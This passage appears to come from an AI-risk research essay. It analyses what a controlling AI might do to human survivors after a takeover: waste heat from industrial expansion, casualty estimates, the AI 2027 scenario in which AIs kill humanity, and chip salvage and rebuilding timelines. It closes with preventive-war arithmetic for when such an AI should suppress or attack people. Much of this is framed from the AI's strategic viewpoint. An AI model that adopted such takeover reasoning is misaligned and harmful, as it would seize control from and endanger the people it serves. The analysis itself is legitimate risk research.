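So going from 1% of the sun's heat to the edge of a runaway takes only about four more doublings. The 8 °C in the table depends on warming staying proportional to the added heat, which it might not. But much of the tropics would probably become too hot and humid for farming, or even for survival outdoors, well before the oceans were in danger.

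A more detailed model leads to much the same conclusion. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) simulated the climate in three dimensions and found a higher threshold than simpler models had. The runaway began when average sunlight reached about 375 watts per square metre, compared with 341 today. The planet would reflect some of those extra 34 watts, but it can't reflect waste heat, so 34 watts of waste heat per square metre should have at least as great an effect. Ten doublings would produce more than that.

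How long this takes depends on how fast energy use grows. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculated that growth of about 1% a year would end habitable conditions on an Earth-like planet within about a thousand years. At 1% a year, energy use doubles every 70 years, so ten doublings would take 700 years. If it doubled every 20 years, as the human economy does, ten doublings would take 200 years. Davidson and Hadshar estimated about one doubling a year for robot factories. If the factories' energy use grew at the same rate, ten years would be enough. For the Earth to become uninhabitable within a few months, as MIRI claims it could, energy use would have to double every week or two.

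These periods would be longer if the AI's industry started small. If it began with 1% of the energy people use today, it would need almost seven extra doublings to catch up, but at one doubling a year that would take only about seven years. The oceans would also delay the warming, because they absorb a lot of heat before the surface gets very hot, but they wouldn't delay it for long if the heat source kept doubling.

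### Where the energy comes from

The calculation holds for energy that adds heat to the Earth. Nuclear fission and fusion do this, and so does power beamed down from space, because it starts as sunlight that would have missed the planet.

Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Panels on ice or pale sand do add some, because they are darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam found that the time limit applies whether the energy comes from a star or from the planet itself, but their result assumes that energy use keeps growing. Growth can't continue for long on the sunlight the Earth already absorbs, since about twelve and a half doublings would use all of it.

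If the AI used solar panels, survivors would run out of land before heat became a problem. Suppose panels produce 40 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, which is generous by today's standards. Six doublings would then need 32 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Africa. Eight would need 128 million, which is most of the land on Earth. The AI could float some of its panels on the sea, but people would still be competing for farmland with panels whose total area kept doubling.

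Industry in space would release its waste heat away from the Earth, and its solar panels wouldn't cover farmland. An AI that moved most of its industry off the planet early could leave the Earth quite liveable, as long as it didn't collect so much sunlight that the planet froze, as in Soares's example of enclosing the sun.

Soares doubts that an AI would skip over the Earth, even for a short time. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he recalls that burning the living things on a square metre yields about as much energy as collecting ten days of the sunlight that falls there, though he warns that he hasn't done the calculation for years. That much energy would matter little to an AI that expects to last for billions of years, unless it is in a hurry. Soares thinks it might be, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach and an AI that set off sooner would reach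 more of them.

An AI might also limit the heat to protect its own computers, which are harder to cool in hot surroundings. Once the Earth got too warm, it might reflect some sunlight away or build elsewhere. But machines can work at temperatures that would kill people, so an AI that waited until the heat impaired its computers could easily act too late for the survivors.

### How Greenblatt divides the deaths

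Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would cause extinction in about a quarter of cases and kill about half of all people on average. These estimates also depend heavily on industrial growth. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, he divides the deaths among three causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% of people dead on average |
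| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people dead on average |
| An AI that actively wants people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The takeover figures apply only if industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. They include people the AI kills afterwards to strengthen its hold on power, and these killings are the closest to the rebuilding argument. The chances of extinction add up to about a quarter, but the average tolls in the last column can't simply be added, because the same person could die from more than one cause.

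Greenblatt thinks an AI with effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of expansion. But he thinks even a very small reason could be enough to spare them, because doing so would probably slow the expansion by less than a month. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either from its own preferences or from a deal with someone else who cares about them. If it does, he sees a 20% chance that the motive isn't enough, because the AI might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, several AIs might be racing one another, or the AI might never act on such a small priority. Together, these estimates give people about a 70% chance of surviving the expansion. Greenblatt then lowers the risk a little further, because some AIs might care about people a good deal and others might not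 want to expand quickly.

The result depends heavily on the 85%. A commenter on the notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% instead of 85%, and leaving the rest of that step unchanged, lowers people's chance of surviving because an AI cares slightly from about 70% to 12%. Nobody has good evidence for either number. "Reasons to leave human industry alone" covers why an AI might care at all.

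Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct only if everyone dies within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Greenblatt's estimate that someone survives roughly 75% of takeovers therefore includes any in which the AI keeps all the survivors in shelters, with no land to rebuild on. On these figures, survivors would have room to rebuild after at most about 75% of takeovers, and possibly a good deal fewer.

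### People in the way

In the best-known story about what might follow a takeover, people also die because of industrial growth. This story is the "race" ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to replace themselves with a joint successor that serves them rather than either country. Its robot economy grows to fill large parts of the ocean and the special zones that governments set aside for it. For about three months the AI builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment" and kills them in a surprise attack. Drones then hunt down the few survivors in places like bunkers and submarines.

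When the AI in the story kills people, they aren't rebuilding anything. Most are living comfortably on a generous basic income, and the stated reason for the attack is that the AI wants to expand onto their land. It may also see them as a threat, since one of its predecessors designed its own successor to eliminate potential threats. The AI's treatment of the last survivors is still relevant to rebuilding. People in a bunker would barely obstruct a solar farm, so an AI that hunts them down has either decided to leave no one who could cause trouble later or finds the extra effort trivial.

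In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, disputes the scenario's ending. He objects that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029 in the same scenario. If defensive technology advanced as quickly, he argues, people would be much better protected against disease and hacking, and such a clean annihilation would be unlikely. He thinks a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a strong position, because it would have a lot to lose, though he doesn't expect people to win a war against one.

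Buterin acknowledges that this depends on three conditions. Local authorities must run the world's physical security, and the AI must not control all of them. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It also must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to people. The misaligned AIs would therefore have to develop the defences against themselves, and they could sabotage whatever might stop them. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimate for robot factories, suggested that people might notice the sabotage. Kokotajlo thought the AIs could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would work, and that people would never agree on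 whether this showed bad intentions.

Kokotajlo's argument is stronger if an AI is already in control, because control as defined here rules out all three of Buterin's conditions. Buterin's reply mainly addresses whether an AI could take control and how many people would survive the attempt. His deterrent also works only against an attack, and an AI that overheats the planet by building power stations doesn't have to risk attacking anyone.

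But Kokotajlo conceded that events would probably be less tidy than the scenario, and that he could imagine a messy war instead of a single clean strike. A messy war is more likely to leave the scattered people and broken industry that the rebuilding argument depends on. It could also damage the AI's own factories, which would delay the heat and the loss of land.

### Neglected or already managed

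If survivors needed thirty years to get a basic industry going, and the AI ignored them while its energy use on Earth doubled every year, the land might become too hot or too crowded long before they finished. The AI would never have to suppress them, because neglect would be enough to kill them.

This is a problem for the rebuilding argument. An AI with large, long-term aims has the strongest motive to guard against rivals, but it usually also has the strongest motive to expand, and its expansion might make suppressing them unnecessary.

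If the AI keeps the Earth habitable on purpose, it has to limit the heat it produces and leave people enough land, so it must know roughly where they live and what they need. It is then managing them, not neglecting them, much as a park service manages the animals in a reserve. Checking whether anyone was building a chip factory would take little extra effort.

In a third situation, the Earth stays liveable without the AI intending it. The scenario in which the AI ignores villagers until they get a generator running belongs here. The AI might have moved its industry into space early, have aims that don't require much growth, or be recovering from a war. Greenblatt points out that if several AIs share power, one that wants rapid growth may be enough to cause it, unless the others agree to prevent it or fight. He also thinks an AI that doesn't want to expand quickly might still kill people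 as a side effect of something else. With luck, survivors could last a few decades, but the rebuilding argument only works if they last long enough to become dangerous.

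## How soon survivors could build AI or serious weapons

How long survivors would need depends mostly on what the takeover left behind. With working AI chips and a stored copy of a capable model, they could run an AI within weeks. If they had to repair the factories that make chips, they would need years. A few thousand people with no industry would need centuries. These estimates assume the controlling AI doesn't interfere, because the question is what it would face if it left people alone.

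### Salvaging chips and models

Large AI models are trained and run almost entirely on specialised chips. Analysts measure the chips' combined computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's widely used H100 counts as two. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026) that the world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. The news site The Decoder reported that these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

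The stock is much larger now. Epoch AI also estimates that it tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million arrived that year. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch's Josh You found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 would add about 25 million more, for a total of roughly 40 million.

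Survivors would need very few AI chips to run a model. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or learned numbers (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on one hard drive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 could hold the model, and 24 would leave some memory free for the computation. With the computers around them, 24 H100s might draw 30 kilowatts. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied how civilisation might recover from a collapse, describes a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator. It produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or nearly 6 kilowatts on average. About six such windmills would be enough to run the chips and computers, with batteries for calm days.

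The best models that people can download are only months behind the best commercial ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a commercial model had first reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap is wider for hacking, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and four to seven according to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions and four to six on public ones, so public tests may understate the gap. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Even so, a survivor with one of the best downloadable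 models on a hard drive could probably start from about where public AI stood less than a year before the takeover.

The chips would eventually fail. Epoch AI assumes a typical life of three to six years, but companies often retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power can earn more by giving that power to newer chips. Survivors would have no newer chips, so they could keep using each one until it broke.

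The evidence on how long chips last is patchy. SpaceDaily cites a study by Meta in which 9% of chips failed each year. Goedecke gives more hopeful examples, including Google chips still working after eight years and a university cluster that reportedly lost fewer than 20% of its chips in six years. If failures continued at Meta's rate, 39% of the chips would still work after ten years and 15% after twenty. At the university's rate, at least 69% would still work after ten years and 47% after twenty. Old electronics probably fail faster than this, and survivors would also have to keep fans, power supplies and drives working, though they could take parts from dead machines. Salvaged chips would therefore be useful mainly in the first ten or twenty years.

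### Training a new model on old chips

Survivors might want to train their own model if they had no copy of an existing one or needed a better one. Training takes far more computing than running a model. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the same training would take one chip 460 years, or a thousand chips five and a half months. A thousand H100s need a megawatt or more, which a small hydroelectric station could supply. Survivors would also need the training data and people who knew how to connect the chips into a single machine.

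The computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling quickly. On Epoch's capability index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about one eleventh of the training computation, although Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's computation speculative. GPT-4, from 2023, used more than three times as much computation as Kimi K2.5 and scored only 126. Developers achieve these savings by improving training methods, choosing better data, and training smaller models on the answers of larger ones.

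Running a model of a given ability is getting easier too. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Survivors couldn't count on either trend continuing. Li's figures reflect newer, better chips, so that gain would stop at once. Finding better training methods takes many researchers and many experiments, which also use chips. A few dozen engineers keeping old servers running would make slow progress, and they would have no model to learn from larger than those they had salvaged.

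Survivors would still have every method that had been published or stored, and a salvaged model could do some of the research for them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that downloadable models trail commercial ones by about four months on tasks that take a person eight to twelve hours. A group with one working computing cluster could have more research help than its members alone could provide, at least until the cluster broke.

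### Restarting chip plants

Once the old chips fail, survivors need new ones, and chip plants are slow to restart even when the rest of the world is working normally. In February 2021, a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, and production took about six weeks to return to normal. The 2011 earthquake in Japan damaged the chipmaker Renesas's plant in Naka. The plant took nearly three months to restart production and until September to recover its former capacity, even though carmakers and other companies sent many people to help with the repairs.

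After a takeover, survivors might not have the suppliers that chipmaking now depends on. The most advanced chips require circuit-printing machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which buys parts from thousands of suppliers. Most of those chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, and many of the chemicals come from Japan. Even an intact plant in Taiwan would soon be of little use without replacement parts, chemicals, or the engineers who know why a particular machine keeps going out of adjustment.

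Much simpler products have the same problem. The Long Now Foundation describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, starting with the ore, and ended up with one that worked for thirty seconds.

If the chip plants and most of their suppliers survived, production might resume within a year or so. If only the suppliers survived, new plants could be built in perhaps two to five years, since a plant normally takes two to four. Losing ASML would delay survivors much longer, because its most advanced chipmaking machines took decades to develop, and even engineers with the drawings might need ten years or more to make another.

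Survivors could use older chip designs. The GeForce 8800 GTX, a leading graphics chip of 2006, was made with much less advanced machinery than today's chips. The H100 is roughly 3,000 times as fast, so repeating the training of Kimi K2.5 on 2006 chips would take about 1.3 million chip-years. A country that made 100,000 of them and kept them all running could finish in thirteen years, if it could also work around their tiny memories. Survivors could therefore build an AI without today's chip industry, but they would need something close to the industry of 2006, which was already enormous.

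### Rebuilding industry from scratch

Rodriguez made perhaps the most detailed estimate of how long recovery would take if survivors lost both industry and farming. Farming began separately in several places after the last ice age, so she expects it to return quickly if the climate stays mild. Industrialisation happened only once, in Britain, roughly 10,000 years after farming, so it's hard to tell how lucky Britain was. Her central guess is that industrialisation would take about 10,000 years if history ran again, and her pessimistic guess is 90,000.

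She then estimates how much faster survivors would go because of what was left of the old world:

- Leftover materials, set against used-up natural resources: 0.5 to 1.5 times as fast.
- Knowledge in books: 1.1 to 2 times.
- Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and simple medicine: 1.1 to 3 times.
- Surviving institutions and values, such as the scientific method: 5 to 10 times.
- Possible hostility to technology: 0.9 to 1 times.

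Multiplying these together gives a speed-up of about 3 to 90 times. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years on her central guess, or 1,000 to 33,000 years on her pessimistic one.

Most of the speed-up in Rodriguez's estimate comes from surviving institutions, and she calls that part very speculative. Without that part, the central range becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years. The range also leaves out her uncertainty about the starting figure of 10,000 years, which she thinks could be from 500 to 30,000. She warns that parts of the draft, which she wrote in 2019 and 2020, are likely to be substantially wrong. She later became more pessimistic, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder. One reader thought she was already too pessimistic and expected survivors of most collapses to have technology from well into the twentieth century within ten years.

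Jehn (2024) instead adds up how long each stage took in the past: about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society, and 500 to industrialise, for a total of about 5,000 years (range 3,400 to 8,500). Survivors who kept farming and writing would mainly face the last 500. China went through much of that last stage in about 50 years, cutting the share of its workers in farming from 80% to 25%, but Jehn points out that it could use the knowledge and technology of countries that had already industrialised. Survivors would have only the books and abandoned machines of such countries, so it seems likely that they would take somewhere between 50 and 500 years.

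Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book on rebuilding civilisation, supervised Rodriguez's work. She also drew on conversations with Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on collapse and recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*. Their agreement with her is therefore weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be. Long Now quotes Dartnell's answer to whether people could industrialise without fossil fuels as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". He thinks a small population might manage with wood for heat and renewable electricity, if it still knew how to build efficient turbines and engines.

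Jehn shares the worry, because people have already dug up much of the coal and metal that was easiest to reach. Rodriguez replies that a lot of coal is still near the surface. One open mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, report that better surveys cut estimates of the world's coal reserves by two thirds over two decades. But the estimates still include about a trillion tons, and a hundred years of mining at that mine's 2018 rate would use only 1% of it. Whether survivors live near any of this coal matters more than the total.

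Metal may be easier to get than it was the first time. Cities hold huge amounts of refined steel and copper, and survivors could melt it down without finding or smelting ore. (An AI that was expanding its own industry might want the same scrap, of course.)

For a very small population, having too few people is a bigger problem than coal. The chipmaker TSMC alone employs about 80,000 people. Ten thousand survivors would have to feed themselves, teach their children and make everything else before anyone could specialise in chips. If they needed an economy of ten million people, less than half the population of Taiwan, it would take them about 230 years to reach that size at 3% annual growth, or nearly 700 years at 1%.

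Skills can also disappear while a population is small. Rodriguez writes that some Pacific islanders forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and that people mostly lost the ability to make concrete after the Romans, even though the Pantheon was still standing. She thinks books would prevent the worst of this, and she counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. People can learn germ theory and crop rotation well from books, but it is harder to learn how to run a complicated machine that way.

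*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) argues that a civilisation can shorten its recovery time by storing knowledge and seeds in advance. A salvaged AI model would be an unusually good store of knowledge, because it could answer questions and help find mistakes. The published estimates don't allow for this. If even one group kept a model running for its first twenty years, the group might use it to train a generation of engineers who would otherwise have had only books.

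### What weapons could damage

Survivors' weapons would matter to the AI only if they could damage something it needed. A disease used as a weapon could kill millions of people without harming a data centre that robots maintain, so it would matter only if the AI still needed human workers.

Survivors could threaten some of the AI's equipment with physical attacks long before they could make an advanced chip, especially equipment close to where they lived. Countries in the 1940s could destroy power stations hundreds of miles away. Power lines and transformers stand in the open, and losing them can stop a data centre that is itself undamaged. Launch sites are also fragile and few, but they matter only to an AI that still depends on moving things into space.

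Nuclear weapons threaten machines as well as people. Besides the blast, a nuclear explosion can produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics and power grids over a wide area, as Annie Jacobsen discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse*. Survivors would get nuclear weapons fastest by finding existing ones, so an AI would have good reason to secure the world's stockpiles as part of taking over.

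Software can also be a weapon, and survivors would have it as soon as they salvaged an AI model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the downloadable model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The controlling AI's own systems would presumably be much harder to break into than a browser. "How much danger rebuilding would pose to the AI" covers whether survivors could win with any of these capabilities.

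### Three starting points

The table shows how many years survivors might need to build AI or serious weapons from three starting points. An asterisk marks a rough estimate that is not based on a published figure.

| Starting point | Running an existing model | Training a new model | Making new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion people, data centres intact | Under 1* | 0.5–3* | 0.5–15* |
| Ten million people, scattered equipment | 0.5–5* | 3–20* | 40–300* |
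| Ten thousand people, no equipment | 230–3,700*, if a copy lasts that long | 250–4,000* | 230–3,700 |

A billion people with intact data centres would mainly have to restore power and organise themselves. They could make new chips soon if most suppliers survived, but it would take them a long time if they had to replace ASML.

Ten million survivors would first have to gather the equipment scattered among them. Running an AI model takes a couple of dozen good chips in one place, while training one takes perhaps a thousand, with enough spare parts to keep them going for months. If the survivors couldn't collect enough chips within about twenty years, they would have to wait until they could make their own. The estimate for making new chips starts at 40 years, based on the about 60 years the whole world took to get from the first transistor to the chips of 2006. Survivors would know which methods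 worked, but there would be far fewer people to do the work.

The lower end of the range for ten thousand people comes from the population calculation, and the upper end is Rodriguez's central guess. Her range is for industry in general, so chips could well take longer. A model on a hard drive almost certainly wouldn't last two centuries unless somebody kept copying it, which people without computers can't do.

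### Closing the salvage route

The threat of a rival AI is therefore most immediate in the first years after a takeover, when old chips still work and people who know how to use them are still alive. If the AI in control does nothing, a large group of survivors could have a model running before they had rebuilt much else. During these years, the AI in control may also be short of robots and dependent on human power stations.

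But an AI could keep survivors from using the old chips without suppressing industry. In late 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. An AI that had just taken over would probably be running on many of these chips already and would want the rest for itself. It could lock them so they ran only with its permission, which would make more sense than destroying them if it couldn't yet make its own.

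The AI would have to be thorough. If it missed one chip in a thousand out of a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, survivors who brought the missing 40,000 together could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in about four days. Home graphics cards can also run smaller models, and there are so many of them that finding them all would be much harder than taking over data centres. The AI could disable the cards that connected to a network and accept that a few people would run weak models on the rest.

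At Meta's failure rate, fewer than 400 of those 40,000 chips would still work after fifty years, even without further action. The AI would mostly have to lock or destroy the old chips only once, and survivors could keep their tractors, hospitals and power stations. A ban on electricity would also stop people from using salvaged chips, but it would add little once the chips were gone.

Survivors with electricity would still make new chips sooner than survivors without it, and for a large population the difference could be centuries. But the AI would have decades of warning in most cases, because nobody can build a chip industry quickly from scattered equipment. The exception is a large population whose chip plants and suppliers survived. In that case, the AI would have to take over or disable the plants as well as the old chips, and then watch for new ones. "Comparing the five policies by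 cost and risk" covers what that watching would require.

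## How much danger rebuilding would pose to the AI

Survivors who rebuilt their industry would face an AI whose own industry was still growing. Suppose the two start at the same size, which favors the survivors, and that human industry doubles every fifteen years while the AI's doubles every year. After *t* years, the AI's industry is 2^(14*t*/15) times as large as theirs.

| Years | AI's growth | Human growth | AI's lead |
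|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 times | 1.6 times | About 650 to 1 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion times | 4 times | About 270 million to 1 |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion times | 10 times | About 110 trillion to 1 |

Even if the survivors began with a thousand times as much industry as the AI, the AI would catch up in less than eleven years.

The AI's industry couldn't keep doubling forever. If its energy use grew as fast as its industry and began at the 20 terawatts people use today, it would need the sun's entire output after 44 years. The last row is therefore too high unless the AI has reached other stars. But after fifty years, an AI that stopped at the sun's output would still have about two trillion times as much industry as the survivors.

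The danger from an ordinary human economy shrinks every year, as long as the AI's economy keeps growing. If the AI's economy stopped at a thousand times the size of the survivors' economy, they could catch up in 150 years. An AI whose aims don't require much growth would be the easiest to catch, and such aims are one reason the Earth might stay liveable. Even so, the AI would have a century or more to notice and start growing again, and it wouldn't have to stop anyone from building a power station in the meantime.

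Survivors with far less industry could still be dangerous if they had a rival AI that grew very quickly, an ally among other AIs, or a weapon that took far fewer resources to build than any defence against it. They could also be dangerous if the AI depended on a few sites it couldn't replace.

### A rival that grows faster

A rival AI could grow faster than the human economy. Suppose survivors start one when the controlling AI has a billion times its capacity. If the rival doubles every month and the controlling AI doubles every year, the rival gains eleven doublings a year. A billion is about thirty doublings, so the rival would catch up in less than three years.

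It's hard to explain, though, why the rival's power would double every month when the controlling AI's takes a year to double. An AI can become more powerful by improving its software or by getting more machines. Software can improve quickly, but the controlling AI has had longer to improve its own and has far more chips to experiment with. If it has already found most of the possible improvements, the rival can at best match its efficiency. After that, the rival's strength depends on how many machines it has. If the rival had a thousand chips and the controlling AI had a billion, the controlling AI would have a million times as many. To close the gap, the rival would need mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build and are hard to hide.

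The rival would be more dangerous if the controlling AI had stopped improving itself. It might have stopped because it couldn't be sure that a more capable successor would share its aims. A desperate rival might accept that risk and overtake the controlling AI. The controlling AI might also have missed some important method, although survivors with a few old chips seem unlikely to find it first.

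A rival could also avoid needing its own factories by hacking the controlling AI's computers and taking them over. Its chances would then depend mainly on whether attacking computers is easier than defending them.

### When attack is easier than defence

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are inventions that help people, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball. He considers this an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it's false.

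His main example is a world of "easy nukes", where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In one version, people destroy so many cities that society collapses until nobody can build the bombs any more. But survivors remember how to build them, and the danger returns once they relearn how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

If the real world were like this, an AI with equipment on Earth would have a good reason to suppress all technology, because the dangerous technology would arrive early in the recovery and its ingredients would look like ordinary industry. But people have had glass and electricity for well over a century without finding such a weapon. Survivors would mostly be rebuilding technologies that the AI already knew to be safe or dangerous. Of these, nuclear weapons and AI itself are the clearest dangers to the AI in control,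 and both need special materials or equipment that it could watch for. A new technology as dangerous as the imagined weapon would probably have to come from research beyond today's, so a ban on tractors and refrigerators would be a very indirect way to prevent it.

Bostrom also gives the example of a germ that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions. A germ wouldn't harm a self-sufficient AI, but a flaw in software that all its copies shared might. If five people with a salvaged model could find such a flaw in a year, the AI's lead in factories wouldn't protect it.

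Bostrom's argument assumes that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Far more people might be willing to attack an AI that had taken over their world, so a weapon could be harder to make and somebody would still use it. Bostrom also allows that attack may keep its advantage over defence even when technology is as advanced as it can be, in which case new inventions alone couldn't make the AI safe.

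There is little evidence about how likely any of this is. The economist Robin Hanson, in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with weapons such as guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He is writing about groups of humans, though, and an AI would also have to consider weapons that another AI had designed.

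### Sites the AI can't replace

Even a huge industry can depend on a few places, as today's chip industry depends on ASML. Suppose survivors have a 90% chance of destroying any particular chip plant, and the AI can recover if at least one plant is left. The survivors' chance of destroying every plant is 73% if the AI has three, 4% if it has thirty, and about 0.003% if it has a hundred.

The AI would need multiple copies of every kind of plant it relied on, since losing one chemical factory could stop a hundred chip plants that all depended on it. The calculation also assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but a single flaw could stop all hundred plants if they ran the same software.

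Building the spare plants would take time and materials, but the AI would build many of them anyway as it grew. An AI with little interest in growth would have more reason to worry, because it might have to build them purely for safety.

### Helping another AI

If several AIs shared power, human survivors might endanger one by helping another. On the figures above, the survivors' industry after thirty years would be less than a hundred-millionth the size of an AI's, so it could decide a war between two AIs only if they were almost perfectly matched.

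People might have something more useful than factories to offer an AI that is fighting a rival. They might live near the rival's power lines, or hide a copy of the AI on their computers if it loses. A controlling AI that had defeated a rival would then have a reason to inspect human computers even if nobody was trying to build a new AI.

### What moving into space would change

An AI with enough industry in space could survive the loss of everything it had on Earth. This would affect each danger differently.

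| Danger | While the AI depends on Earth | Once it can do without Earth |
|---|---|---|
| A fast-growing rival AI | The rival could seize or hack machines nearby | The rival would have to leave Earth or attack by radio |
| Weapons cheaper than defences | Survivors could reach power lines and data centres | Survivors would need weapons that could cross space |
| Irreplaceable sites | One attack might cripple the AI | The AI could rebuild from copies elsewhere |
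| Survivors helping another AI | Human help might matter in an even contest | Human help matters less, but the AI may be more likely to split |

The AI would gain this protection only if it could make everything it needed without supplies from Earth. Computers on Mars would still be vulnerable if their replacement chips came from Taiwan.

Distance would protect the AI least against software attacks, since a radio signal takes only about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. The AI could keep some copies that accepted no messages from Earth, or run different software in different places. But copies that rarely communicated or ran different software might develop different aims, so these defenses against survivors could put the AI at greater risk from its own copies.

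A few very unlikely disasters could reach even a distant AI. Bostrom mentions the worry that a physics experiment could destabilise the vacuum, causing destruction that would spread far beyond Earth at close to the speed of light. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but Bostrom points out that their analysis could have a hidden flaw, as in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, when scientists predicted 6 megatons and got 15. An AI that worried about this could ban giant particle accelerators and leave the rest of human industry alone.

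### The theory of preventive war

Political scientists have studied when a strong country should attack a weaker one that is catching up. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by agreeing on a division in advance. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may still fight even if they agree about who would win. The rising side can't credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger, so the declining side attacks to avoid having to accept worse terms later, even if it doesn't expect the other side to attack.

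Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have preferred to promise restraint in the Balkans rather than fight, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for a preventive war. Let *f* be the fraction of everything that fighting would destroy, and let *s* be the amount by which the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall. If that side is patient, it does better to fight now when

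*s* × (1 − *f*) > *f*.

Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of winning a war against survivors today, and the war would destroy 20% of everything. If it fights now, it can expect to get 72% of the original total (0.9 × 0.8). If it waits, it has to offer the survivors as much as they could expect to gain by fighting later, and it keeps the rest.

| AI's later chance of winning | Expected share if it fights now | Share it keeps if it waits |
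|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 68% |
| 80% | 72% | 84% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.2% |

The AI should fight now only if its chance of winning is about to fall to 60%, because a fall to 80% isn't enough to justify the destruction. In the last row, the AI is growing stronger relative to humans, so *s* is negative and it has no preventive reason to fight.

A very powerful AI might be able to defeat survivors while losing almost nothing. If *f* were only a billionth, the AI would have a preventive reason to attack as soon as it expected its chance of winning to fall by slightly more than a billionth. A defender of the rebuilding argument can fairly say that such an AI would react to tiny threats, but this holds only if its chance of winning is falling. If that chance is rising, the AI does better to wait, however little a war would destroy.

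The survivors, rather than the AI, have the preventive motive, because their chance of winning shrinks every year. If they are ever going to attack, they should do it early. An AI that expected this might attack first. That would be a reason to disarm people soon after a takeover, but the reason would weaken as the AI grew.

### A sudden jump in human power

Rebuilding could give the AI a preventive motive if it suddenly made survivors much more capable. Suppose they have practically no chance of defeating the AI now, but would have a one-in-a-million chance if they got a rival AI running. Then *s* is about a millionth, and the AI should prevent the jump in capability if doing so would destroy less than about a millionth of everything.

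The AI doesn't have to stop humans from rebuilding while they are still building railways. It loses nothing by waiting, as long as it can still stop them when they start making advanced chips. Acting earlier makes sense only if people could get such chips faster than the AI could notice and respond. That might take only weeks if they had hidden chips from the old world, whereas a new chip industry would normally give the AI decades of warning.

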